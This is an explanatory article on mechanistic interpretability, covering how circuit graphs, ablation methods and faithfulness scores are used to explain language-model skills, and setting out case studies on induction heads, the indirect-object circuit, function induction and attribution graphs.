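# Can circuit graphs explain the language skills of a language model?

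## Circuits, skills and what counts as an explanation

A circuit graph, or circuit, is a small part of a language model's computation that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when researchers switch off or replace the rest. Circuits are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by the calculations inside it. Researchers have published circuits for making a verb agree with its subject, repeating a phrase from earlier in the text, naming a year later than a given one and matching capitals to countries. Many of these researchers say their circuit explains how the model does the task. How well a circuit explains the behaviour depends on which tests it has passed, and the usual test is weaker than the word "explanation" suggests.

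### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A final step turns these scores into probabilities. Almost all the models in this field are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds to it.

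Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (feed-forward layers). An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position so far. It then gives a large weight to positions whose keys match the query well, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. An MLP works on each position separately and transforms the information already there.

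Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that none of these components overwrites the running vector, which they called the residual stream. Each one only adds its output. After layer ℓ the stream is therefore a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the encoding of the token, and each Attn term is a sum over the heads in that layer. The equation leaves out a rescaling step before each component, which interpretability researchers usually treat as a change of scale. A component's input is a sum with one term for every component before it, and each term counts as an edge in the graph, so an edge can run directly from the first layer to the last.

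GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that circuit studies use most, has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph. There are so many partly because each head has three separate inputs, for its queries, keys and values. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the model's input to its logits, usually with at most a few per cent of the edges.

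Researchers have to choose what counts as a node, because the model itself doesn't determine it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a decision made at the start. The nodes can be whole heads and MLPs, single neurons, or a head at one particular token position. A newer approach trains a replacement for the model's MLPs whose units, called features, are easier for people to label, then graphs those features for a single prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that the replacement only approximates the original, so the graph may miss part of what the model does.

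### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and ablation

To study subject–verb agreement, for example, researchers might take a clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are", and a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". They score the model by the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". Then they replace signals inside the model and measure how the score changes.

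The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the circuit can contain. Both prompts mention a cabinet, and both need a verb next. If a component produces the same output on both prompts, swapping those outputs changes nothing, so the component is left out of the circuit, however much the model relies on it to continue the sentence. The circuit therefore describes how the model handles number in that position, but not how it comes to expect a verb at all. Conmy and colleagues found that the methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompt.

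Replacing a signal is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it:

- Zero ablation sets the signal to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts.
- Resampling (also "activation patching" or "interchange") puts in the signal that the same component produced on another prompt, typically the corrupted one.

Zeroing a component can remove more than the information it carries, because components in a trained model seldom output zero. If a head adds some constant amount on every prompt and later layers have adapted to it, zeroing the head removes that constant along with whatever the head carried about grammatical number. The model may then break for reasons unrelated to agreement. In an extreme case, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) report in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that some neurons have activations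 up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and that merely rounding those values is enough to ruin a model's performance. A drop in performance after zeroing such neurons is therefore weak evidence that they belong to any particular skill.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but an average over many prompts may match no state that the model ever enters. Resampling uses a signal that the component does produce, though replacing the signal with zeros sometimes works better. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, Conmy and colleagues' search recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros but did poorly with corrupted prompts. For ordinary language models, however, most recent circuit work resamples.

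### The faithfulness score

To test a finished circuit, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and let the edges inside the circuit carry their current signals, while every edge outside it carries the signal saved from the corrupted run. If E_C is the set of edges in the circuit, the input to a component v becomes

input(v) = Σ z_u over edges in E_C + Σ z′_u over all other edges into v

where z_u is the output of an earlier component u in the current run and z′_u its output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run. Most of the model is outside the circuit, so most of it behaves as though the subject were "key". If the answer is still "are", the circuit has carried the relevant information by itself.

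Scores on different tasks have different ranges, so researchers normalise:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

In this formula, m is the full model's score, m_∅ is the score when everything is corrupted, and m_C is the circuit's score. Suppose the score is the difference between two logits, and the full model gets 4.0, the corrupted model −3.0 and the circuit 3.3. Then F = (3.3 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 6.3 / 7.0 = 0.90, so the circuit recovers 90% of the distance between the corrupted model's score and the full model's. Dividing 3.3 by 4.0 would give 0.825, but that ratio ignores the corrupted model's score.

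An F below 1 means that the circuit lacks some edges that help produce the right answer, while an F above 1 means that it lacks edges that work against that answer, which are also part of the model's behaviour. As the circuit grows, F rises quickly at first and then slowly, because the last few per cent depend on many minor edges. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle therefore aim in both of their papers for circuits with an F of at least 85%. That threshold is a convention, and the remaining 15% may matter a good deal for understanding how the model handles harder prompts.

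The test itself also creates a difficulty. The components inside the circuit keep computing, but their inputs are now partly clean and partly corrupted, a mixture that would never occur in normal use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They made many equal-sized variants of published circuits by swapping some of the parts for others. They then compared a faithfulness score, based on the distance between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, with the circuit's answers on new prompts, which were always produced under resampling. On the task of naming a later year, the variant with the worse answers got the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the score also used resampling, and in 53.4%, close to chance, when the score used zero ablation.

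### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first found circuits by hand, one replacement at a time. Conmy and colleagues automated this search with ACDC, which works back from the output towards the input. At each component, it replaces the signal on one incoming edge at a time with the corrupted signal and runs the model. If this increases the output distribution's distance from the full model's by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On the later-year task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and researchers had already identified all 68 by hand. ACDC needs a separate model run for each edge it tests, and the threshold and the order of the edges can affect which ones remain.

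Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those thousands of runs with an estimate. For an edge from u to v it computes

effect ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∇m

where ∇m is the gradient of the score with respect to v's input, that is, how fast the score changes as that input changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every edge at once, and researchers keep the edges with the largest values, positive or negative. The weakness is that a gradient describes only the slope at one point. If the score happens to be flat at the clean prompt and falls steeply a little further on, EAP gives an important edge a value near zero.

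Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov designed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to fix this. It blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, computes the gradient at each blend and averages the gradients. Five blends were enough in their experiments. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

The remaining family of methods finds circuits by training. Each edge or component gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted signals. An optimiser adjusts all the masks together, pushing as many as possible to zero while keeping the output close to the full model's. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 at the end gives a circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, learned masks usually give smaller circuits than the other methods, but the training adds randomness and depends on settings such as the learning rate.

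Geng and colleagues also compared equal-sized circuits from these search methods on four language-model tasks. Even under ordinary resampling, the circuit that gave worse answers had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. When the researchers restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent misrankings, 96 of the rankings reversed. So a better search won't necessarily find a better circuit, because the score that guides it can be higher for the worse one. The score also varies with other choices in the analysis.

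Researchers often compare two circuits by counting the parts they share. One measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one circuit has 100 edges, another has 400 and they share 60, the IoU is 60/440, or about 0.14. IoU depends heavily on the circuits' relative sizes. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the IoU would be only 0.25. High overlap with a trusted circuit also does not guarantee that a new circuit works. EAP's circuits shared many nodes with circuits that researchers had found by direct replacement, but they were still less faithful than EAP-IG's on some tasks, presumably because a few missing edges can cut a route that many shared nodes depend on.

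### Induction, a mechanism in full

All of these methods return a list of edges, which doesn't show what the parts compute. The best-known explanation of what parts compute is for a simple kind of copying. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a language model continues with "ley". It can do the same with an invented name, so this copying doesn't require memorizing the books.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "ley", it adds a record that the preceding token was "Durs". At the second "Durs", a head in the second layer, called the induction head, forms a query from that token and compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. Those keys include the records from the first layer, so the best match is the "ley"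 that followed the first "Durs". The induction head attends there, copies the token's identity, and raises the logit of "ley".

The graph has only an edge from the previous-token head into the *key* input of the induction head, edges from the token encodings into both heads, and an edge to the logits. The account of shifted keys turns this graph into a mechanism and makes predictions that the graph alone doesn't. The procedure needs two attention layers, for instance, and models with only one have no such heads. It should also work on any tokens. Elhage and colleagues fed the model random sequences of tokens, repeated three times, so that knowledge of English couldn't help, and the heads attended where predicted. They also checked the weights and found that the relevant matrices did match identical tokens and did copy the attended token.

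This is close to the best evidence available, and it applies to toy models. For larger models, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, settled for defining an induction head by its behaviour, as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. They wanted to show that such heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as it gets more context. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

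A definition by behaviour leaves the mechanism open, because a different mechanism can produce the same result. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two. In the alternative, a first-layer head at the *second* "Durs" finds the earlier "Durs" and fetches its position, and the second-layer head uses that position in its query to attend to the token after it. The outputs are the same, but the information travels through the query and the first-layer head does a different job. Someone who measured only attention and copying in the second-layer head could not tell which mechanism the model used.

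Copying may also involve more than one mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found a separate set of heads that copy whole words or meanings rather than single tokens. Disabling the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

### Datasets, tasks and skills

A dataset is a collection of prompts. A task adds corrupted versions of those prompts, the expected answers and a score. A skill is the general ability that researchers hope the task draws on. Circuit methods use only the task. Barez and colleagues say that researchers in this area define a capability by a dataset that exercises it, and count a circuit as a success if it recovers performance on that dataset.

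A task can cover much less than the skill it is meant to test. A speaker who has mastered agreement can manage it in questions, across long relative clauses and with invented nouns. A circuit found using two thousand prompts that all stop just before the verb may or may not be what the model uses in those cases. Filtering the prompts narrows the task further. For their task on categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov dropped the prompts on which GPT-2 small did poorly and kept 198. This is sensible because a behaviour has to exist before anyone can locate it, but the circuit then describes the model's successes rather than its general grasp of categories.

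A single task can also draw on several skills. Hanna and colleagues' 2025 study includes a version of the wug test in which the model must complete "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" with "trults". To do so, it has to recognize that the number calls for a plural and form one. In the much-studied indirect-object task, the model must work out which of two people receives a gift. It could do this by keeping track of the situation or by knowing that people don't give things to themselves, and we can't tell which from the task's label.

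### Three claims

Researchers use circuits to support claims of quite different strength, and it helps to have names for them.

The preservation claim is that the model still gives its usual answers on the task when everything outside the subgraph is ablated. Faithfulness measures only this, so it doesn't show that the intact model needs the circuit. If two independent groups of heads can each supply the subject's number, either group would pass the test alone, and a researcher who found one might never suspect the other. Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that circuits are both necessary and sufficient for a task. That is the right aim, but a high F establishes only sufficiency, and Barez and colleagues report that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve together because models have redundant routes.

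The specificity claim is that the subgraph is necessary for this skill and not for others. The test reverses the faithfulness test by ablating the circuit, leaving the rest of the model alone and measuring the damage on several tasks. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of the effect on the target task divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control tasks. If ablating an agreement circuit lowers the score by 3.0 points on agreement and 0.5 on each of two controls, specificity is 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75. How informative this figure is depends on the controls. Almost any grammatical circuit would look specific to agreement if the controls were arithmetic and capital cities; pronouns or plurals would be a harder test. Ablating a random set of components of the same size gives a further check, because removing enough components from any part of the model does harm.

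The mechanism claim is that we know what the parts compute and that the model works that way. It needs a description that could turn out false. Suppose the description is that a certain head carries the information that the subject is plural to the position before the verb. Then replacing that head's signal with one from an unrelated sentence should change nothing if that sentence also has a plural subject, and should make the model more likely to predict "is" if its subject is singular. Researchers have turned the two halves of this test into general methods, called causal scrubbing and interchange interventions. A part can pass such tests without being specific to one skill. Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads also take part in more abstract kinds of pattern-matching, so knowing exactly what a head computes does not tell us which skills would get worse without it.

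## Close studies of single behaviours

Claims about mechanism take more work than the other claims researchers make with circuits. To support one, researchers usually pick a narrow behaviour and work out what each group of components does, one group at a time. The best-known example is a 2022 study that used a sentence about two people in a shop.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure for finding it is to list the names so far, drop any that has occurred twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups.

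| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | mark where the repeated name first stood |
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | mark the same place by another route |
| S-inhibition | last token | second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
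| Name mover | last token | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | last token | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | last token | either name, depending on the head | take over when the name movers are missing |

The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The score, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged 3.56, and the model ranked "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time. But the average probability of "Mary" was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task and model, counts 79.7% of its prompts as correct, presumably because it excludes those on which some third word came first. As in the agreement example, the circuit mainly covers the choice between the two names.

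To find the heads, Wang and colleagues worked back from the output using a technique they call path patching. It replaces a head's signal only on the direct routes from that head to a chosen target, such as the logits or another head's queries. Ordinary resampling replaces the signal everywhere, so the effect can also reach the output through later heads. The researchers took the replacement signals from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

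Patching the paths from three heads in layers 9 and 10 to the logits cut the score sharply. These name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit. To check the heads' weights, the researchers passed the vector at a name's position through a head's output matrices, as if the head were attending only to that position. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads pass the same test with the sign reversed, and they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's losses when it is wrong by making it less confident.

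The name movers attend to "Mary" because four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 change the name movers' queries. When the researchers patched the routes from these four heads, attention moved from "Mary" to the first "John". The heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. The position signal has the larger effect.

That position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads, as patching experiments confirmed. Patching in those heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal reduced the score at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads pass on the name's location rather than the name itself, like a pointer in a computer program.

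This is an unusual role for an induction head. According to Elhage and colleagues' work on toy models, it should copy the token that followed the first "John", but here that token is "went", which does not help. Studying the head's usual behaviour on repeated text would not have revealed its role in this circuit. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce the position signal, and they did not have time to check the duplicate-token heads' weights.

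### Backup heads, completeness and minimality

When the researchers then ablated all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the logit of "Mary". The researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, only four of these closely resemble name movers; two copy both names equally, and the other two favour "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

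Backup heads make it harder to judge a circuit by faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average signals lowered the score from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the full model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, so faithfulness alone would make the smaller circuit look better even though it omits the backups.

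Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the model react alike to damage. Let m(X) be the average score when only the components in X keep their own signals. For a set K of components in the circuit C, and the full model M,

incompleteness(K) = |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

If the circuit C omits a backup for the parts in K, removing K ruins the circuit but not the model, so the difference between their scores is large. A complete circuit has a small difference for every K. There are far too many sets to try them all, so the researchers tested a sample. When they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the difference was small for the full circuit but clearly large for the smaller one. They then built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and some reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score. Both circuits did about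 equally badly on this test. The sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation, so the account misses something about how the 26 heads interact with the rest of GPT-2.

Minimality is the opposite check, for parts that do not belong. Removing a head that has a backup may change nothing, so the test first removes a helpful set K, often the rest of the head's own group, and then measures the head's effect:

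minimality(v) = |m(C∖(K∪{v})) − m(C∖K)|

Every head in the circuit had some K for which this came to at least 1% of the original score. That threshold is low, and the researchers chose K separately for each head, but the result rules out heads that contribute nothing.

Wang and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict an error. If GPT-2 avoids predicting names that occur twice, mentioning Mary again should make it less likely to predict "Mary". Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause raised the share of prompts on which "John" beat "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Their analysis also does not cover the altered prompts, because the S-inhibition heads now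 attend to the second "Mary" as well.

### Function induction

GPT-2's training data must have been full of sentences about giving things to people. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a task that is probably very rare in training data, addition in which every answer is one too high. Given 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, the model should complete "3+3=" with 7. All six models they tested learned this from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples. The paper studies the circuit in Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters and 672 attention heads.

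Ye and colleagues applied path patching to pairs of prompts with the same sums, one with shifted answers and one with ordinary answers. If a head's signal from the ordinary prompt moves the model's answer from 7 back towards 6, the head helps to add the one. Ten heads had direct effects on the output larger than 2% of the difference between the two prompts. Four of them, in the last two layers, attend mostly to the current token and seem to assemble the final answer. The other six attend from the last equals sign to the answers in the earlier examples. The researchers then traced the inputs to these six and found eight more heads, which attend from each example's answer to the equals sign just before it.

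From this they infer the following mechanism. At "2+2=", the early layers have already computed 4, but the next token is 5. The eight previous-token heads encode this difference at the 5. At "3+3=", the six "function induction" heads retrieve the difference and add it to the initial answer, 6. This works like ordinary induction, except that the heads copy a function instead of a token.

With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 got 86% of the shifted sums right. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with those from ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference. Zero and mean ablation gave the same result as this resampling.

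To see what each head contributes, Ye and colleagues took its output from a shifted-addition prompt and inserted it into a prompt with no addition, such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would otherwise repeat the 3. They did this for every digit x, for the six heads and for three weaker ones. One head in layer 39 raises the logit of x+1. Another raises all digits greater than x, a third suppresses x, and a fourth suppresses x−1. No single head implements the full "+1" function, but the nine together shift the prediction up by one. This experiment comes much closer to explaining the mechanism than the ablation does, because it shows that the heads have the predicted effect outside the task used to find them.

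The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker. Its faithfulness is 78.4%, but on shifted prompts the circuit alone still favours the ordinary answer (such as 6) over the shifted one (such as 7) on average. The logit of the ordinary answer minus that of the shifted answer is 7.17 for the full model on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on shifted ones, while the circuit alone gets 0.56 on shifted prompts. Adding six more heads raises faithfulness to 89%, which corresponds to a score of about −0.3, slightly in favour of the shifted answer. Two of those six heads fit none of the three groups. Also, one function induction head is in layer 25, but the earliest previous-token head on the researchers' list is in layer 29. Signals only travel from lower layers to higher ones, so the head in layer 25 must get its information from somewhere else.

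### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Arithmetic still has familiar content. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) removed it by arranging random words in one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, so the model couldn't rely on having seen the words together. After "dog cup dog" and "sun key sun", for example, the model should complete "pen hat" with "pen". Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters got 95% of such problems right after two examples.

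The proposed mechanism has three stages:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the second "dog" attend to the first one. They carry forward its place in the triple and little about the word, so the result is roughly "same as the first item".
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last item of each example and predict that the same role comes next.
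- In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished triple, "pen", and copy it.

Yang and colleagues' main test checked whether attention heads carry a word itself or its role in a pattern. "Dog cup dog" (ABA) and "cup dog dog" (ABB) end in the same word, but that word repeats the first item in ABA and the second in ABB. The researchers copied the signals at that word from ABB prompts into ABA prompts that ended with the unfinished triple "pen hat". Heads that carry the role should change the model's answer from "pen" to "hat", while heads that carry the word should leave it unchanged. A small set of early heads produced the change, as did a set of middle-layer heads at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule fixed and swapped the two words of the unfinished triple. The attention patterns also largely matched the account.

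The ablations removed the heads in each group in order of their effect in this test, starting with the largest. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for all three groups. The control runs removed the lowest-ranked heads from the same layers, and nearly all the heads had to be removed to do as much damage. This shows that the model needs the top-ranked heads. However, the lowest-ranked heads are a weak control because they had the least apparent connection to the task. Heads that matter for some other task would have made a stricter one.

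The variables are not perfectly abstract either. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts and found that those of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads grouped mostly by role but kept some trace of the particular word. They conclude that the model implements an approximate version of the three stages, which might also explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

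### Attribution graphs

All of these accounts are about attention heads. GPT-2 small can lose almost any single MLP and still pick the right name, but Wang and colleagues found that it fails without all the MLPs after the first layer, and they left open what those MLPs do. MLPs are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues address this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, by training a substitute for the MLPs that consists of millions of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

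Replacing the model's MLPs with these features gives the replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. Among prompts that an 18-layer test model got right with less than 80% confidence, the best replacement model chose the same next token on 50%. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add an error node at each layer and position to supply the difference between the real MLP output and the features' reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The output then matches the original's exactly by design, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

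With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is how active s is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. The resulting attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten at the cost of about 20% of the explained behaviour, and the researchers group the remaining features by hand. An open-source library, circuit-tracer, draws the same kind of graph for models with public weights.

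One circuit graph traces the addition 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The graph has two main kinds of route. On one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

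The intermediate feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs it because a single step can't compute the sum. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. Suppose one feature responded to every pair with the sum 5, including 1+4 and 2+3. Its total input over those two pairs would equal its total over 1+3 and 2+4, because the same four numbers contribute. So it would also have to respond to at least one of the latter pairs, neither of which sums to 5.

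To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the real model. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit route and left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. There is good evidence that the two routes are separate, but less for the details of how the model combines them.

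The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports a stricter kind of test, in which the researchers replace one intermediate step with another. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, although the graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

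Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why heads attend where they do. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the step from the idea of an opposite to the idea of "large" seems to work by changing attention, so the graph doesn't show it.

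### From a prompt type to a skill

These researchers can defend a claim about mechanism for the prompts they tested, because they predicted how the output should change when a particular signal changed, and the predictions were mostly right. A skill covers more than one type of prompt, and two of the 2025 studies also examined the same components in other settings.

Ye and colleagues ablated their six heads on four further tasks: addition where every answer is two too high, multiple-choice questions where every answer is shifted forward by one letter, a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, and addition in base 8. Accuracy dropped substantially on all four, but Gemma-2 still got some of the multiple-choice and cipher answers right, so other parts of the model must contribute to those two tasks.

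Base-8 addition shows why a shared component is weak evidence for a shared skill. In base 8, 25+16 is 43, while the ordinary sum is 41. A model can get 43 by doing ordinary addition and adding 2, but this only works when the last digits carry. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma-2 made an unneeded adjustment in 7% of the sums without a carry and failed to adjust properly in more than 80% of those with one. Its correct answers come partly from a learned adjustment, and someone looking only at accuracy might have thought it had some grasp of base 8.

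Haiku's addition features are also active outside arithmetic prompts. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. This is better evidence for a general ability than more prompts of the form "a+b=" would be, because nothing in the citation looks like a sum.

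A component is harder to call specific to one skill when the model uses it for many tasks. Gemma-2's six heads are also active in ordinary addition, where they strengthen the correct answer. In Llama 3, the heads that matter most for symbolic induction are largely the same heads that carry task information in other kinds of learning from examples (scores for the two roles correlate at 0.82). Disabling either set would probably impair much more than the behaviour researchers were studying when they found it.

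Yang and colleagues also looked for their heads using only problems that the model had solved, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as a biased sample of successes. In their study of rhyming verse, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the poems. The graphs don't show whether the model plans only some of the time or the replacement features miss the plan in the other half. To support a claim about a skill, researchers would need to make predictions for prompts that weren't used to find the circuit, including different sentence forms and cases where the model fails. They would also need to explain what triggers the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how Haiku detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the two numbers to add, and in ordinary text that may be the harder part of the skill.

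## Extracting one skill as a set of paths

The researchers in these case studies each started from a type of prompt and explained how a model completes it. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to start from the skill instead. They collected more than 10,000 texts that call for one of three skills: the previous-token skill (receiving information from the token before), induction, and in-context learning, which here means answering in the pattern set by worked examples in the prompt. They then looked for "skill paths", which are chains of components in GPT-2 small that appear when a text calls for the skill and disappear in matched control texts.

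They conclude that simple skills lie in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers, which they call stratification, and that the paths of complex skills contain those of simpler skills, which they call inclusiveness. Using control texts to separate one skill from others is an improvement on ordinary circuit discovery. But the paper's tables conflict with full inclusiveness and don't show whether the paths are specific to the skills they are named after.

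### Two complaints about circuit graphs

A model usually needs more than one skill to process ordinary text. If some texts in an induction dataset also contain sums, the circuit may include parts that do arithmetic. A faithfulness score won't reveal these parts, because they help reproduce the model's output. Chen and colleagues report that drawing texts at random from several domains doesn't solve the problem.

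For example, researchers found a circuit in Pythia 70M, a small open model, that continues a numbered list, writing "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. As Mueller (2024) recounts in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, the circuit turned out to combine two mechanisms. One gives the next item in any numerical or ordinal list, and the other copies earlier parts of the text by induction.

The other complaint is that pruning methods such as ACDC test one edge at a time, but a skill may depend on several components that work together in a chain. Chen and colleagues name two ways such tests can mislead, preemption and non-transitivity, both ideas from the philosophy of causation.

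*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) gives a military example of preemption. A general's order makes a private charge, but a major stands by as a backup, so the private would have charged anyway. If we ask only whether the private would have charged without the general, we wrongly conclude that the general's order had no effect. GPT-2's backup name movers raise the same problem, since they take over when researchers ablate the name movers.

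Preemption is closely related to overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each would have been enough. *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, by Andreas and Günther, gives the example of two people who each throw a rock at a window. Chen and colleagues cite Mueller for preemption, but his paper introduces the problem as overdetermination. Both preemption and overdetermination can make a test of single edges fail. Suppose a score equals the larger of two signals, both of them 1, and the corrupted value of each is 0. Replacing either signal alone leaves the score at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0. ACDC would delete whichever edge it tested first and keep the other, because the score would then depend on it. The finished circuit would therefore show only one of the model's two routes.

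Non-transitivity means that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Something similar can happen in a language model. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit of "are" through a later head and subtracts 2 through another route. The later head depends on the early one and the output depends on the later head, yet ablating the early head leaves the output unchanged.

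Mueller expects this to be normal in neural networks. Dependence is certain to carry over if every route between the two ends passes through the middle component and the first component alone can put the middle one into any of its possible states. A single head or neuron is unlikely to meet these conditions, because many other components influence it and many routes bypass it.

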